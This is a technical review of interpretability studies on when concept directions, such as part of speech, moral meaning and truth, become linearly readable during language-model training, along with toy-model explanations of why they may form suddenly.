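A probe can show that a concept is readable at a given checkpoint, but not whether training is currently acting on it. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of this, Concept Energy, in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They applied it to 12 concepts at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Five are word statistics, such as how common a token is. Four are syntactic, including part of speech and a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The other three are name type, noun type and verb type.

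The measure starts from the gradient of the model's loss with respect to an activation. This is a vector $g$ that gives, for each number in the activation, how much a slight change would raise or lower the error in predicting the next token. If the gradients point mostly along a concept's directions, the loss is sensitive to that concept. With $U$ standing for the $k$ perpendicular directions that a probe uses, the share of the gradients' squared length along those directions is

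$$\pi = \frac{\sum \lVert U^{\top} g \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert g \rVert^2}$$

where both sums run over many positions in ordinary text. In activations with $d$ numbers, $k$ random directions would capture a share of $k/d$ on average. The researchers therefore compute

$$\text{OE} = \log_2 \frac{\pi}{k/d}$$

which they call Optimization Engagement. It is 0 if the concept's directions do no better than random ones, and it rises by 1 each time their share doubles. They then do the same for a probe trained on a control task with random labels and subtract:

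$$\text{Concept Energy} = \text{OE}_{\text{real}} - \text{OE}_{\text{control}}$$

For example, the part-of-speech probe on Pythia-410M uses 15 directions in activations of 1,024 numbers, so random directions would capture about 1.5%. If the real probe's directions captured 5.9% and the control probe's 2.9%, the two engagements would be 2 and 1, and Concept Energy would be 1. The measured median Concept Energy from step 64 onwards was 0.38, which means the real directions captured about 1.3 times the control directions' share, relative to what random directions would capture.

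Wang and colleagues expected Concept Energy to peak before a concept's readability rises fastest. They measured readability by selectivity and defined its fastest rise as the point of greatest gain per unit of logarithmic time. The first clear peak in energy came before this point for 11 of the 12 concepts in the 410M model and for 9 in the 1B model.

This order depends heavily on which peak they use.

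| Event in the energy curve | 410M: earlier / same time / later | 1B: earlier / same time / later |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest point | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total energy reached | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

About 45% of the layers' curves have more than one peak, and always taking the first one favours early dates. Some of these first peaks may be noise. In the 410M model, verb type has the longest lead, with an energy peak about 60 times earlier in training than the steepest rise in readability. But its energy is among the weakest of the 12, at a median of 0.10, so a small fluctuation could be mistaken for a peak. The rule also requires a peak to be large compared with the curve's highest value over the whole run, so it can't be applied until training ends.

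It is more certain that the two curves have different shapes. Probe scores usually rise to a plateau. Energy for part of speech peaks once and then declines, while energy for token frequency falls and rises again late in training, long after the concept has become readable. Training can therefore keep changing how a model represents a concept after the probe score levels off.

The study also shows that averaging over layers can be misleading about when a concept becomes readable. In Pythia-1B, the readability of token frequency rose fastest between steps 32 and 64 in five layers, and between steps 512 and 1,000 in eight others. The average step falls between these two periods, when readability was rising at its fastest rate in at most one layer.

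### From loaded words to meaning in context

Reblitz-Richardson's study of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model covers concepts closer to those that matter for safety. It uses checkpoints taken every 1,000 steps, up to step 36,000. As in Pythia, 1,000 steps cover about 2.1 billion tokens, so the step numbers are comparable with Pythia's.

The table compares four kinds of minimal pair. The second column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only single words. The third gives the first checkpoint at which probe accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reached 0.70.

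| Difference between the two sentences | Accuracy from words alone | Step at which probes reach 0.70 | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A morally loaded word ("betrayed" or "greeted") | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
| A positive or negative adjective | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.98 |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.77 |
| Correct or incorrect grammar | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.77 |

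The order of the onsets exactly matches how easy each set is to classify from words alone. So, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, the onsets by themselves can't distinguish learning to combine words from learning harder vocabulary.

The pass mark of 0.70 also exaggerates the gaps. It lies 43% of the way from chance to the final accuracy for moral words, but 73% for grammar. Two curves that rose over the same steps, one to 0.96 and one to 0.77, would therefore pass 0.70 at different times. We also shouldn't read much into the difference between steps 5,000 and 6,000, because when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the context test with four different splits of the data, the onset came at step 4,000 twice and at step 7,000 twice.

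Differences in timing between moral themes are even less reliable. The moral words cover six themes, such as care and authority, and probes first reach perfect accuracy on them at different checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 3,000. But each theme has only 16 test sentences, so Reblitz-Richardson rightly treats the order as noise.

The transfer test, which uses a sentence construction the probe wasn't trained on, gives better evidence that moral meaning in context comes later. A classifier that uses only words scores about 0.60 on this test. The probe started at 0.55, reached 0.67 at step 2,000, 0.78 at step 5,000 and about 0.82 by step 9,000, then barely changed. Most of the transfer that word identity can't explain therefore developed between steps 2,000 and 9,000.

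Reblitz-Richardson also concludes that properties of single words appear sharply, going from chance to their plateau within a single interval of 1,000 steps, while properties of word combinations appear gradually. The study's results for moral words don't support this. Average accuracy was 0.59 at step 0, 0.73 at step 1,000 and 0.94 at step 4,000, so less than half of the rise happened in the first interval.

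The contrast also depends on plotting training steps on a linear axis. The transfer score took 7,000 steps to rise from 0.67 to 0.82, but going from step 2,000 to step 9,000 is only a little over two doublings of training time. For moral words, the second part of the rise alone took two doublings, from step 1,000 to step 4,000. Relative to how long the model had already trained, meaning in context didn't emerge any more gradually than the loaded words did.

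### Why is grammar late in one study and early in the others?

Liu and colleagues found that models learn grammar fast, yet in OLMo 2 it was the last of four concepts to become linearly readable. Much of this disagreement disappears when we convert steps to tokens. The first 20% of RoBERTa's training covers about 25 billion tokens, and OLMo 2 reaches step 6,000 after about 13 billion. Those 13 billion are only 0.6% of the 2.2 trillion tokens used to train the final checkpoint in Reblitz-Richardson's study. Grammar can therefore come after loaded words and still come before most facts.

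The gap with Pythia is harder to explain, because syntax became readable there within the first few hundred steps. In Pythia-410M, selectivity for part of speech rose fastest around step 500. Wang and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether the upcoming verb is singular or plural. Its selectivity rose fastest around step 300, even though the sentences contained misleading nouns between subject and verb. These points are 12 to 20 times earlier than step 6,000.

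But the studies use the word "syntax" for different tasks. Part of speech is a property of one word and can usually be guessed from that word alone. Whether the coming verb is singular or plural is harder to guess, but a rule based only on the last word before the verb is right 85% of the time, compared with about 93% for the probe after 1,000 steps. Reblitz-Richardson instead tested whether a whole sentence is well formed. "She handed finished the report" contains exactly the same words as the correct version, and the probe has to find one direction that covers swapped words, wrong verb forms and misplaced auxiliaries.

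The probes also read different activations. Reblitz-Richardson averaged the activations of all the tokens in a sentence, which dilutes an error that affects only two of them. The Pythia probes read the activation at the word being labeled, or at the position just before the verb, where the model needs the information. Averaging may therefore explain why the final accuracy for both grammar and meaning in context was no higher than 0.77, but the model's size, 1 billion parameters, could also explain it. Reblitz-Richardson suggests repeating the test on larger models to find out, but one could also probe a single token position at the existing checkpoints.

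### After the score levels off

By step 4,000, the probe for moral words had nearly reached its ceiling, and its accuracy couldn't reveal much about the remaining 32,000 steps. Reblitz-Richardson therefore measured how much random noise the probe tolerates. For layer $\ell$ with activations $h_\ell$, the critical noise is

$$\sigma_\ell^{*} = \min\{\sigma \in S : \text{accuracy on } (h_\ell + \varepsilon) < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

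where $S$ is a list of noise levels from 0.1 to 100. In words, it is the smallest noise level on the list that pushes accuracy below 0.6. If true and false examples of a concept lie far apart, or if the activation carries the concept in several ways at once, it takes more noise to confuse the probe.

Averaged over layers, critical noise rose from 0.5 at step 0 to 18.3 at step 4,000, then fell to 4.7 at step 36,000, while accuracy stayed near 0.95. Reblitz-Richardson found that the scale of the activations accounts for most of the change, which might otherwise suggest that the representation became brittle after it formed. The same amount of noise matters more when the activations are small. When the noise was set relative to their typical size, its critical level barely changed, from 13.8 to 15.0.

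An experiment with further training provides some evidence that robustness can change independently of accuracy. Starting from the checkpoint at step 1,000, Reblitz-Richardson trained one copy of the model on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on text by Darwin. All three ended with probe accuracies of 0.74 to 0.75. The copy trained on repeated statements tolerated less noise, with an adjusted critical level of 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the others. The 95% interval for its difference from the fable-trained copy barely excludes zero, running from 0.01 to 0.91.

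Noise tolerance is therefore worth reporting alongside accuracy, if researchers adjust for scale. In this run, noise tolerance doesn't show that moral words kept developing after step 4,000.

### Features that nobody chose in advance

All the results so far depend on which concepts the researchers thought to label. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large collection of directions, called features, without labels, and rebuilds each activation from a small number of them. Researchers can then inspect what the active features have in common.

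This works less well across training, because a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint numbers its features independently, which makes matching them error-prone. A crosscoder instead learns one set of features for all checkpoints at once, so each feature keeps its identity while its direction and strength can change. According to He and colleagues, in 2026 Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders on activations from 400 million tokens of text, and Ge and colleagues used 800 million. Both groups then related the features' development to the model's behaviour.

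He and colleagues adapted the method to the rows of the readout. They combined six measures of change, such as how far features rotate and how much their strengths shift, and looked for when these changes coincided. In all three Pythia models they tested, the changes coincided between steps 512 and about 1,600, just after most of the word categories had become readable. Twenty of the 21 crosscoders they fitted to Pythia gave the same period.

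They describe this window as narrow, at 0.4–1.1% of the way through training. But they searched only windows whose last training step was about 3.2 times the first. Any such window near the start covers a tiny fraction of the run, while one at the very end would cover more than two thirds of it. Their result shows that change was concentrated early, but the window's width doesn't show how abrupt the change was.

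Most features did not form in that window either, and at most 2% of them reached their greatest strength there. Many peaked between steps 16 and 128 and then weakened, so the window is partly a time when early features fade. In the two smaller models, others peaked late in training. A probe that detects "animal" at both step 256 and step 100,000 could therefore be relying on different features at each step.

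How many features belong to each type remains unclear, because the answer depends on researchers' choices even when an algorithm finds the features. In one crosscoder for Pythia-160M, 43% of the features were strong early and then decayed, 7% persisted and 50% emerged late. With a narrower crosscoder and a stronger penalty on using many features, the figures for the same model were 7%, 83% and 10%.

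In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the changes coincided most between steps 9,000 and 28,000, or 1–3% of the way through the first stage of training. This could easily be chance, since the changes coincided at least as much in about one in eight randomly shifted histories. The model's readout also grew more gradually, over most of training. So the early burst may be weaker in models trained for longer, or it may be specific to Pythia.

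### Which concepts come early, and which late?

The next table compares the main points in training by how much text the model had seen. These points mark different things, so only large gaps between them mean much.

| Concept | Model | What the date marks | Billions of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of the coming verb | Pythia-410M | steepest rise | 0.6 |
| Part of speech | Pythia-410M | steepest rise | about 1 |
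| Word categories | Pythia-160M | onsets | 0.3–2.1 |
| Morally loaded words | OLMo 2 1B | accuracy of 0.70 | at most 2.1 |
| Positive or negative adjectives | OLMo 2 1B | accuracy of 0.70 | 2.1–4.2 |
| Moral meaning in context | OLMo 2 1B | transfer rises from 0.67 to 0.82 | 4–19 |
| Correct grammar of a sentence | OLMo 2 1B | accuracy of 0.70 | about 13 |
| Most facts and common sense | RoBERTa | 97% of best score | over 64 |

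Concepts that can mostly be identified from a single word become linearly readable first. Part of speech, broad word categories and loaded words all become readable within the first few billion tokens. Whether the upcoming verb should be singular or plural also becomes readable this early, even though it depends on an earlier word, perhaps because it is so often needed to predict the next word.

Concepts that require combining several words become readable later in training and often remain harder to read. In Wang and colleagues' study, a linear probe on Pythia-1B at the end of training explained 89% of the variation in how common a token is, 63% of the variation in how strongly it goes with the token before it, and only 18% for the additional link to the token before that. Two of their syntactic concepts, the length of a grammatical link and the depth of a word in the sentence, never reached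 positive selectivity in either model, because random labels attached to words were easier to read than the true ones. Binding, which also depends on several words, kept improving through most of the available checkpoints in the larger Pythia models.

Facts and common sense are the slowest to appear, although the evidence comes from RoBERTa's predictions, not from probes. The prediction scores were also unstable, and some fell as training went on.

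For concepts that become linearly readable later in training, the rise in readability takes more steps, but not clearly more doublings of the step count. The main rise took about two doublings for moral meaning in context, much the same as for loaded words. There are no comparable measurements for facts.

None of these studies tracked truth or deception, two of the concepts with reported thresholds in model size. If the pattern holds, truth should become linearly readable late in training. A probe can read whether "Paris is in France" is true only if the model has learned the fact and can combine the words. For the same direction to work on "Paris is not in France", the model must also handle the negation.

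## What could make a concept direction form suddenly?

Checkpoint studies can show when a concept direction appears, but not why it forms quickly or slowly. Researchers have looked for explanations in models small enough to analyse completely. Some of these models show a smooth rise that only looks steep, while others have a real threshold in training time, model width or the amount of data.

### Slow growth, fast growth, slow growth

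Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved the equations for how a concept direction develops in a simple network. Their inputs vary in shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). The average activation for red squares minus the average for red circles gives the shape direction among red things, $u_{\text{red}}$, and blue things give $u_{\text{blue}}$ in the same way. The abstraction score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

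$$\alpha = \frac{u_{\text{red}} \cdot u_{\text{blue}}}{\lVert u_{\text{red}} \rVert \, \lVert u_{\text{blue}} \rVert}$$

The score is 1 if shape has the same direction in both colours, 0 if the two directions are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. In Marks and Tegmark's number statements, truth corresponds to shape and the wording ("larger" or "smaller") to colour. Judging from their plots, the score was close to −1 in the 13-billion-parameter model and close to 1 in the 70-billion-parameter one.

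The score largely determines how well a probe transfers. If a probe learns shape from red examples, and its scores on blue examples are roughly normally distributed, its error on blue examples is about

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\lVert u_{\text{blue}} \rVert}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of those scores and the cutoff is halfway between the blue averages. If $\lVert u_{\text{blue}} \rVert$ is four times $\sigma$, the error is 2% at a score of 1, 12% at 0.6, 50% at 0 and 98% at −1.

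Why would the two directions differ at all? Part of the activation depends on shape alone, and another part depends on the combination of shape and colour. The combination part adds to the shape direction in one colour and subtracts from it in the other. If the shape part has length 2 and the combination part has length 1 at a right angle to it, the two directions are (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their cosine is 3/5, or 0.6. In general, if $\nu$ is the squared length of the combination part divided by that of the shape part,

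$$\alpha = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}$$

The combination part is noise as far as shape is concerned, so $\nu$ is a noise ratio. Here it is 1/4.

During training, the strength $\lambda$ of each part (its squared length, up to a constant) follows

$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \frac{2\gamma\,\lambda\,\lambda_x\lambda_y}{(1+\gamma\lambda)^2}$$

where $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_y$ measure how strongly that part appears in the inputs and in the targets, and $\gamma$ is a constant. While $\gamma\lambda$ is far below 1, the denominator hardly matters and $\lambda$ grows in proportion to itself. This is exponential growth, but from such a small start that little seems to happen. Growth is fastest at $\gamma\lambda = 1$. After that the denominator takes over, because the network already predicts its targets fairly well and little error remains to drive further change. The strength then grows only with the square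 root of time, so doubling it takes four times as much training.

Since both parts end up growing with the square root of time, their ratio settles down. If the noise ratio is $\nu_x$ in the inputs and $\nu_y$ in the targets, the final score is

$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

With both ratios at 0.25, the square root is 0.25 and the final score is 0.75/1.25, or 0.6. The score doesn't climb steadily to that value. The table gives the values from the equations for this example, starting with both parts equally weak. One unit of time is how long the shape part initially takes to grow by a factor of 2.7.

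| Time | Strength of shape part ($\gamma\lambda$) | Strength of combination part ($\gamma\lambda$) | Abstraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 2.3 | 0.01 | 0.0012 | 0.79 |
| 9.4 | 1 | 0.0018 | 0.996 |
| 79 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 250 | 20 | 2.4 | 0.78 |
| 5,200 | 100 | 23 | 0.62 |

The combination part initially grows at a sixteenth of the rate, so the shape part soon becomes much larger and the score comes close to 1. Then the shape part's growth slows, the combination part catches up, and the score falls. Yang and colleagues prove that the score overshoots like this whenever $\nu_x\nu_y$ is below 1 and the score starts below its final value. The smaller the initial weights, the closer the score gets to 1 and the longer it stays there. A probe that transfers well halfway through training could therefore transfer worse at the end.

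Growth in these equations is continuous, but it can still look sudden. The shape part takes 4.6 units of time to grow from 0.1 to 1, whatever its starting strength below 0.1. Reaching 0.1 takes 4.8 units from a starting strength of 0.001, but 18.6 units from a billionth. Smaller initial weights therefore lengthen the slow early period but not the rise that follows. Extra layers increase the difference between the two periods, because early growth in a linear network with $L$ hidden layers is proportional to $\lambda^{2-1/L}$ instead of $\lambda$, which makes the start slower and the acceleration stronger. The score can also follow an S-shaped curve if it starts near −1, changing little at first, then rising quickly through 0 and levelling off. These rises are steep but predictable, at least for someone who can measure the faint early growth.

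The equations don't give a threshold size either. If the inputs have a score of 0 and the targets 0.9, the last layer's score ends at 0.63 with one hidden layer, 0.85 with six and 0.89 with 32.

These results come from a network much simpler than a language model. It is linear, has only two concepts, and its output layer is always optimal for the current activations. The predictions about depth and initial weights also held in small image networks trained on coloured shapes. The score of one such network rose, fell and settled well below 1. The only language model tested was Gemma 4, after its training had finished. Yang and colleagues removed a nonlinearity just before its final activations, which made the directions for 18 bilingual concepts (such as English versus Spanish) more parallel and raised probe accuracy by about one percentage point. This supports a separate prediction, that nonlinearities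 weaken abstraction, but doesn't test how the directions develop during training.

A direction that grows smoothly can also become visible at a definite moment. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, studied a linear network whose weight matrix starts random and has to learn one signal direction. Each update shrinks the random part slightly and adds a little of the signal. With a square matrix and random weights of standard size, the signal emerges from the noise once the network has learned half of it. If each update covers 1% of the remaining distance, this happens at about step 69. In a very large matrix, one of the leading directions lines up with the signal only after that point.

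PCA plots like Marks and Tegmark's also depend on how strong the signal is relative to the noise, so truth could appear suddenly in such a plot even while its direction strengthens steadily in the model. A probe trained on enough labels could detect the direction earlier.

### Too many concepts for the available width

A network may also leave a concept out because it has no room for it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of numbers, called features, through a narrower layer and rebuild the list on the other side. Each feature is usually 0 and otherwise random between 0 and 1. For a list $x$, the network computes

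$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training reduces the squared error on each feature, multiplied by that feature's importance. Each column of $W$ is a feature's direction in the narrow layer, and a column of length 0 means that the network ignores the feature. Superposition means representing more features than the layer has dimensions.

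A network with one dimension for two features can keep only the first, with $W = (1, 0)$, only the second, with $W = (0, 1)$, or both, with $W = (1, -1)$. In the last case, a positive $h$ represents the first feature and a negative $h$ the second. This works perfectly unless both features are active at once, when they partly cancel.

Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance $I$, and let each be active with probability $p$. If the network ignores the second feature and always guesses its average, the expected loss is

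$$I\left(\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}\right)$$

If it shares the dimension, with no bias $b$, the loss is

$$\frac{(1+I)\,p^2}{6}$$

Sharing is therefore better once $I$ exceeds $2p/(4-5p)$. This threshold is 0.67 for features active half the time, but only 0.06 for features active a tenth of the time, because rare features are seldom active together.

At the threshold both arrangements have the same loss, so the best achievable loss changes without a jump. But the best direction for the second feature jumps from length 0 to length 1, a qualitative change that a smooth loss curve wouldn't reveal. Elhage and colleagues found the same abrupt switch in trained networks, using ten runs for each combination of importance and sparsity (how rarely features are active).

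A model's width limits how many features it can represent, which leads to threshold sizes for individual concepts. In networks with 400 equally important features, doubling the width doubled the number represented. If features vary in importance, a wider network should also represent less important ones. Suppose a model fits two features per dimension. With 1,024 dimensions it represents the 2,048 most important features, and with 2,048 dimensions it represents the top 4,096. A concept ranked 3,000th would be missing from the narrower model and present in the wider one. Pythia's binding threshold lies between models of these two widths, but the ranking in this example is invented, and other differences between the models could explain the threshold.

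In this account, each concept has its own threshold, which depends on how useful and how common the concept is, whereas Teo and colleagues propose a single minimum width for abstract concepts. The reported thresholds do vary from concept to concept.

Wu and Wei's smooth law relating probe error to model size doesn't rule out a sudden onset. A wider network can also give the features it already represents more room, which reduces interference between them, so probe error could keep falling smoothly after the onset. All of Wu and Wei's models may already be past the onset.

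It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models. Elhage and colleagues chose the features themselves, made them independent in the main experiments, and say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, add that the original study covered only networks with unlimited data. A probe might also be able to read a concept that the model ignores, because concepts in real text are correlated and the probe could predict it from others that the model does represent. The size sweeps don't test this account directly, because their models differ in more than width.

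### Facts first, truth later

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that representing truth helps a model predict the next word if false statements tend to appear together. For example, a text that claims the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to claim that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can then give the second a higher probability, which lowers its loss.

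Their evidence for this clustering is weak. It comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were false, so two events picked at random would both be false 0.044% of the time. For two events from the same article, the rate was 0.09%, about twice as high. But the annotators labelled an event "false" when the article presented it as not having happened, so an article that correctly reports a cancelled meeting contains a "false" event without saying anything false.

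To test whether clustering is enough, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention layer on sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute, as in "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random. Once the model knows the facts, the first pair shows whether to trust the second. With many possible attributes, using this information lowers the average loss on the last token by

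$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. This is 1 bit if half the sequences are true, 0.08 bits if 99% are, and 0.01 bits if 99.9% are.

The simplest version of the model detects falsehood by cancellation. Its attention layer averages two contributions. The subject adds its memorised attribute and subtracts itself, while the attribute adds its matching subject and subtracts itself. These four terms cancel for "France's capital, Paris", but all four remain for "France's capital, Rome", so the activation is longer.

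At this stage, true and false pairs differ in the length of the activation rather than along a direction, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe can separate them. The next operation, normalisation, makes them separable by rescaling every activation to the same length. If every contribution has strength 1, the component that marks a token's position is 1 in both cases before rescaling, but the whole activation has length $\sqrt{2}$ after a true pair and $\sqrt{3}$ after a false one. Rescaling therefore leaves the position component at 0.71 for true pairs and 0.58 for false ones, a difference that a linear probe can read. It also shrinks the scores for the next attribute after a false pair, so the model becomes less confident.

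The mechanism depends on memorised facts, because without them there is nothing to cancel. In a version with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and $\rho = 0.99$, the model first memorised the facts, within 1,000 batches. The linear separation appeared abruptly, but only after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the model stopped confidently giving the correct attribute in false sequences. A higher $\rho$ delayed the separation, as one might expect from the smaller reward. The separation still appeared at $\rho = 0.999$, but not when every sequence was true.

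The theory explains the order of events better than it explains the delay. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version, three very large training steps are enough to build the whole structure. They leave open how the delay depends on $\rho$.

The same order appeared in small transformers, with up to nine layers, trained on pairs of English sentences that were either both true or both false. Each model learned only one type of fact, such as who works where, so this doesn't show that a truth direction transfers between types of fact.

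Tests on large pretrained models support parts of the account. In Llama 3 8B, the correct answer was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Steering the model from "false" towards "true" tended to raise that probability again, so the truth direction affects how the model responds to false context.

However, the sudden onset did not appear in Pythia-6.9B. Ravfogel and colleagues tested its checkpoints on sets of statements where those before the last were either all true or all false. They measured how often the model completed the last statement correctly and how well a linear probe detected whether the earlier statements were true.

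| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 0.242 | 0.587 |
| 5,000 | 0.435 | 0.648 |
| 10,000 | 0.547 | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 0.655 | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 0.772 | 0.802 |
| 110,000 | 0.849 | 0.835 |
| 143,000 | 0.875 | 0.831 |

Completions reach half their final level around step 5,000, and the probe is halfway from chance to its final score around step 10,000. So truth lags behind recall by only a factor of two, compared with more than seven in the small model. The probe also starts improving long before recall levels off. The AUROC of 0.383 at step 0, where 0.5 is expected, suggests that these scores are noisy, but noise can't make a sudden rise look like one lasting tens of thousands of steps. Ravfogel and colleagues suspect that the two phases overlap because real training keeps introducing new facts. They also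 did not find that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia. The separation builds up across many layers, so Pythia probably computes truth differently from the small model.

### When scattered examples connect

A threshold can also come from the structure of the data. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2025) compares learning a concept to percolation, in which randomly placed links suddenly join into one large network.

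A model's training text might mention a man walking, a lawyer walking and a stoic lawyer, but never a stoic man. These examples link "man" to "stoic" through "walk" and "lawyer", so a model that follows such links could infer that a man can be stoic. With few examples, most words belong to small separate clusters, and the model can make few inferences of this kind. Beyond a certain number of examples, the clusters merge and most pairs in the category become connected.

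Suppose a category has $E$ entities and $K$ properties, and the model has seen each possible pair with probability $p$. An entity links to $pK$ properties on average, and each of those links to $pE$ entities. Every round trip therefore multiplies the number of entities reached by $p^2EK$. Below 1 the chain dies out, and above 1 it spreads, so the threshold is

$$p_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{EK}}$$

With 90 entities and 1,800 properties, $p_c$ is 0.0025. About 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs are enough.

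At the threshold, the largest cluster starts to grow from almost nothing, so the curve bends sharply but doesn't jump. The bend gets sharper as the number of words increases. Percolation makes the distinctive prediction that quadrupling the number of properties should double the time to onset, because the number of pairs needed is $EK \times p_c = \sqrt{EK}$.

Lubana and colleagues tested this on a transformer trained on an invented language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties in ten categories. It learned grammar within about 100 steps. At around step 1,000, its ability to match subjects, verbs and objects jumped from almost nothing to perfect. Its accuracy at matching entities with descriptive properties stayed a little above 10%, the level of random guessing among ten categories, and later rose slowly to 30–35%. The researchers estimated that memorised pairs alone could have raised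 it to 20% at most, so the model was generalising to new combinations.

When the researchers varied the number of descriptive properties, the start of this climb shifted in proportion to the square root of that number, as predicted. The ability to unscramble descriptive sentences also came later with more properties, but the delay grew with their number raised to the power of 1.5, so quadrupling the properties would delay it eightfold. The researchers have no explanation for this larger exponent.

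The match in scaling is good evidence that the account holds for the invented language. But the measurements came from the model's output, not from linear probes, so they don't show that a direction for the category appears when the clusters merge. The account would also fit some concepts more naturally than others. Animal names appear with many of the same verbs and adjectives, so "animal" could plausibly emerge from linked examples, but it is less clear what would link examples of truth or deception.

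### Measurements that would tell the mechanisms apart

These mechanisms can operate together, and each can produce a curve that looks steep on a linear axis. They differ in what happens before the rise and in what makes the rise come earlier or later.

| Mechanism | Course of the onset | What should move it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth from small weights | Smooth, with exponential growth before it is visible | Size of the initial weights, noise ratios in the data |
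| Limited width | Absent in narrow models, present in wider ones | Width, and the concept's importance and rarity |
| Truth built on memorised facts | Rises after recall | Recall, and the share of false text |
| Percolation | Flat, then a sharp bend | Number of entities and properties |

To look for growth from small weights, researchers could measure how far apart true and false examples lie, in standard deviations, at closely spaced early checkpoints. Exponential growth would appear as a straight line on a logarithmic scale well before the probe reached useful accuracy. This test takes thousands of examples per class. Researchers could also compute the abstraction score at the same checkpoints, using directions fitted separately to affirmative and negated statements. A score that peaks and then falls would favour Yang and colleagues' account, because none of the other accounts predicts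 it.

Testing the limited-width explanation requires models that differ only in width and are trained on the same text. More training should eventually make the concept readable in a narrow model that is merely slow to learn it, but shouldn't help one that lacks room for it. Pythia-410M failed at binding throughout its training, which fits a lack of room, but training it several times longer might still change the result.

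The most useful step for truth would be to record which facts the model can recall at each checkpoint and score the probe separately on known and unknown facts. Under Ravfogel and colleagues' mechanism, the probe should stay at chance on facts the model hasn't learned. Researchers could also train models on text in which true and false statements are equally common but don't cluster. If a truth direction forms just as early, clustering doesn't produce it.

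Testing the percolation explanation requires training a probe for category membership on some entities in Lubana and colleagues' setup and testing it on others. If the direction forms when the clusters merge, it should appear twice as late in training each time the number of properties quadruples. If the direction already exists when the model's performance starts to climb, something else must cause the bend in the performance curve.

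## Can many sudden onsets add up to a smooth curve?

Theories of sudden formation mostly concern one concept in one network, but probe studies usually report averages over many facts or sentences, and averaging can hide sudden jumps. There is good evidence that concepts form at different times, but the evidence that each one forms suddenly comes mostly from models' outputs rather than their activations.

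### How often a model has seen the facts

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations, which pair subjects with objects, such as musicians with their instruments. Given "Miles Davis plays the", a model has an activation $s$ for the name at a middle layer and a final activation $o$, from which it predicts "trumpet". The layers in between compute some complicated function $o = F(s, c)$, where $c$ is the rest of the prompt. Near any one subject, a smooth function is almost linear, just as a short piece of a curve is almost straight:

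$$F(s, c) \approx W s + b$$

Merullo and colleagues computed $W$ and $b$ for eight subjects and averaged them. If the relation is linear, this map should work for all the other musicians. To test this, they ran the map backwards to find how Miles Davis's activation would have to change for the answer to become "guitar", made the change, and checked the model's answer. The relation's causality score is the share of such edits that succeed, and they call a relation nearly perfectly linear if its score is above 0.9. This test is stricter than linear decodability because the edited activation has to change the model's output.

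"On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models" measured 24 relations at eight checkpoints of two early OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and in the finished version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion. It also counted how often each subject appeared near its object in the training text. Average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations whose pairs had co-occurred, on average, at least 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and about 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it didn't matter when in training a relation reached that count. Relations that were frequent enough tended to be linear by the first checkpoint, after 41 billion tokens.

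If these figures hold, more data can make up for a smaller model. A relation whose pairs co-occur 2,000 times on average in the full training text is above the threshold for OLMo-7B and below the one for OLMo-1B, so someone testing models of increasing size would probably find a threshold between 1 and 7 billion parameters. They would find no threshold in that range for a relation with 10,000 co-occurrences. Training the smaller model on four times as much similar text should have about the same effect as making it seven times larger. But size can't be the only factor, since GPT-J is only slightly smaller than OLMo-7B but needs twice as many co-occurrences. Merullo and colleagues say that three models are too few to draw conclusions about size.

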